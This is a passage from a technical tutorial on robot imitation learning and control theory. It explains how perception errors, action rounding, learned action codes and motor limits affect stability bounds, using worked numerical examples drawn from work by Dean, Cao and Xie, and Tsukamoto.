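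Dean and colleagues prove that for a certain class of systems we can't relax the condition g·S < 1, even though it assumes that the errors always push the robot the wrong way. If g·S reaches 1, some perception error with that slope prevents the robot from settling at its target.

They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a vehicle that used images from a dashboard camera. One of their perception systems was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. Standard controllers drove the vehicle away from the training data, and perception then failed. Controllers designed to satisfy the condition kept it close to the data by reacting less to perception errors, which also limits how closely they can follow a target.

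### Rounding as an action error

Rounding is easier to handle because we know the size of the error in advance. With the 100 bins from the first section, each component of a robot's action is off by at most 0.01. With four components, the whole action is off by at most √4 × 0.01 = 0.02 at every state. If the loop with the unrounded policy has C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, rounding causes a deviation of at most 0.4.

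Rounding and observation errors must together fit within the same clearance. If each contributes up to 0.02, the limit on the deviation is 0.8, which is too large. Using 400 bins per component reduces the rounding error to 0.005 and the limit to 0.5.

This calculation requires a certificate for the unrounded policy. A policy trained to predict bins directly may have no unrounded version, so Cao and Xie start from the dynamics and the expert instead. Their stability condition compares a run of the expert with a run of any other policy under the same random disturbances. As long as the actions in the two runs have never differed by more than a limit d, the gap between the states must stay within a bound that depends on those differences. The condition allows a small probability of failure, since random disturbances can push the system out of its stable region.

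They also show how to find d. Suppose the dynamics contract within some region, with C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, and the expert's noise-free path stays at least 2m inside it. Half of this margin covers random noise and half covers action differences, so for long runs d is m·(1 − ρ)/C. For d to be 0.02, m must be 0.4, so the path must stay at least 0.8 inside the region. Suppose also that there are 100 steps, two state variables, two action components, an expert Lipschitz constant of 0.02, and noise of standard deviation 0.002 in the state and 0.001 in the action. The probability of failure is then at most about 0.5%.

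### Why the policy must be smooth as well

The stability condition compares the learner's whole action with the expert's, including any difference that arises after rounding moves the learner slightly off the expert's path. If the learner then chooses a very different action, stable dynamics do not limit that difference.

Cao and Xie therefore require that a small change in state rarely changes the action. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise, this follows from the overlap between the action distributions at nearby states. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the average action has Lipschitz constant 5. At two states 0.001 apart, the distributions overlap by about 98%, so we can pair the random choices to make the two actions identical about 98% of the time.

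This is why the effect of rounding grows polynomially with the number of steps H. A rounding error ε_q causes a gap between states of order ε_q, so the chance of choosing a different action at any step is also of order ε_q. Over the whole task the chance is of order H·ε_q, and a different action can cost at most the total reward H. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, Cao and Xie bound the lost reward by a constant times

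H·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²·ε_q,

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Ignoring the constant, the second term is 100 for H = 100 and ε_q = 0.01, which is all the reward available. It falls to 1 only when ε_q is 0.0001. Polynomial growth is far better than exponential growth, but it can still leave an uninformative bound. The noise that makes the policy smooth is also an action error, and in this example it is typically ten times larger than the rounding error.

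A policy without randomness can't meet this condition unless its action stays constant nearby. Cao and Xie therefore let two actions count as the same if they differ by at most k·ε_q. With uniform bins and a policy of Lipschitz constant L, the rounded actions at two states a distance r apart differ by at most L·r + 2ε_q. For the result to stay within the tolerance as the state drifts, L must be below

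(k − 2)·(1 − ρ)/((k + 1)·C).

For C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, this is always below 0.05, the same threshold at which κ removed the bound, and for the same reason. The constants now describe the open loop, so the policy's entire reaction to a deviation counts as an error. If L is small enough, the reward lost to rounding is only of order H·ε_q. A policy with L = 5 is a hundred times too sensitive for this argument, although its closed loop could still be stable.

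### Uniform bins and learned codes

Some robot policies use learned codes instead of uniform bins. A network learns a short list of actions that reproduces the expert's actions with a small average error. But the error can still be large for actions the expert rarely takes, and the learner may take those actions often.

Cao and Xie build an example with the dynamics x(t+1) = 0.2·x(t) + 0.3·u(t) and the expert u = arctan(x). The dynamics and the expert's loop are both stable, and the expert's runs settle at zero. A code can trap the learner in three steps (the numbers here slightly adjust theirs):

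1. Very close to zero, the code replaces the expert's action with about 0.004, which moves the state to about 0.001.
2. There the code outputs 1, which throws the state to about 0.3.
3. At 0.3 the code outputs about −0.19, which brings the state back to between 0.001 and 0.002, and the second step repeats.

An expert run passes through the trap at most a few times on its way to zero, so the average rounding error on the expert's data is only about 0.004 over 10,000 steps. But the learner keeps jumping between 0.3 and nearly zero, and its actions are off by about 0.75 on average. Uniform bins of comparable accuracy can't cause this because they never replace an action near zero with 1.

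If a code isn't smooth, Cao and Xie suggest running the policy in a learned model of the dynamics and executing the resulting actions on the real robot. The simulated states stay close to the expert's, so the policy is unlikely to reach states where the code fails. The rounding term falls from order H²·ε_q to H·ε_q, which matches their lower bound. The robot runs without feedback for the whole task, so the method needs a stable open loop and an accurate model. Cao and Xie suggest using it for short stretches, much like action chunking.

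### Stable but unsafe

All of these bounds measure distance from an intended trajectory, so they can't show that the trajectory itself is safe. For example, suppose a robot starts at x = 0 and moves according to dx/dt = −(x − 2), with a wall at x = 1. The loop contracts at rate 1, and action errors of 0.01 shift the robot's position by at most 0.01, but it still hits the wall after about 0.7 units of time. Faster contraction toward x = 2 would only make it hit the wall sooner. A policy that reliably imitates a dangerous demonstration has the same problem.

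As with the quadrotor, a certificate can fail because the motors can't deliver the action it assumes. In the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t), the policy u = −0.2x is stabilizing. If the motor can't exceed 0.1 in either direction, the policy reaches this limit at |x| = 0.5, and beyond |x| = 1 the motor is too weak to bring the state back. Starting from 0.9 without errors, the state moves to 0.89 and eventually returns to zero. If an action error weakens every action by 0.02, the state moves to 0.91 instead and keeps growing. The certificate for the unlimited policy would have bounded the deviation by 0.2.

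The tutorial by Tsukamoto and colleagues includes the motor's limits in the calculation that chooses the feedback. If no permitted action makes the loop contract fast enough, the calculation relaxes the contraction inequality by the smallest amount possible, and this amount adds to the bound on the deviation. The bound then accounts for the motor's limits, but it may be too large to be useful.

Small deviations can also matter when a task has a sharp threshold, such as a peg that either enters a hole or jams. Cao and Xie assume that the reward changes gradually with the state and action. If the reward falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.001, its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, and a deviation of 0.2 gives a loss bound of 200, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 per step. It is better to treat the far side of the threshold as unsafe and calculate the clearance. With C =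 2 and ρ = 0.9, a clearance of 0.001 allows action errors of at most 0.00005. At L = 5, the observation would have to be accurate to within 0.00001.
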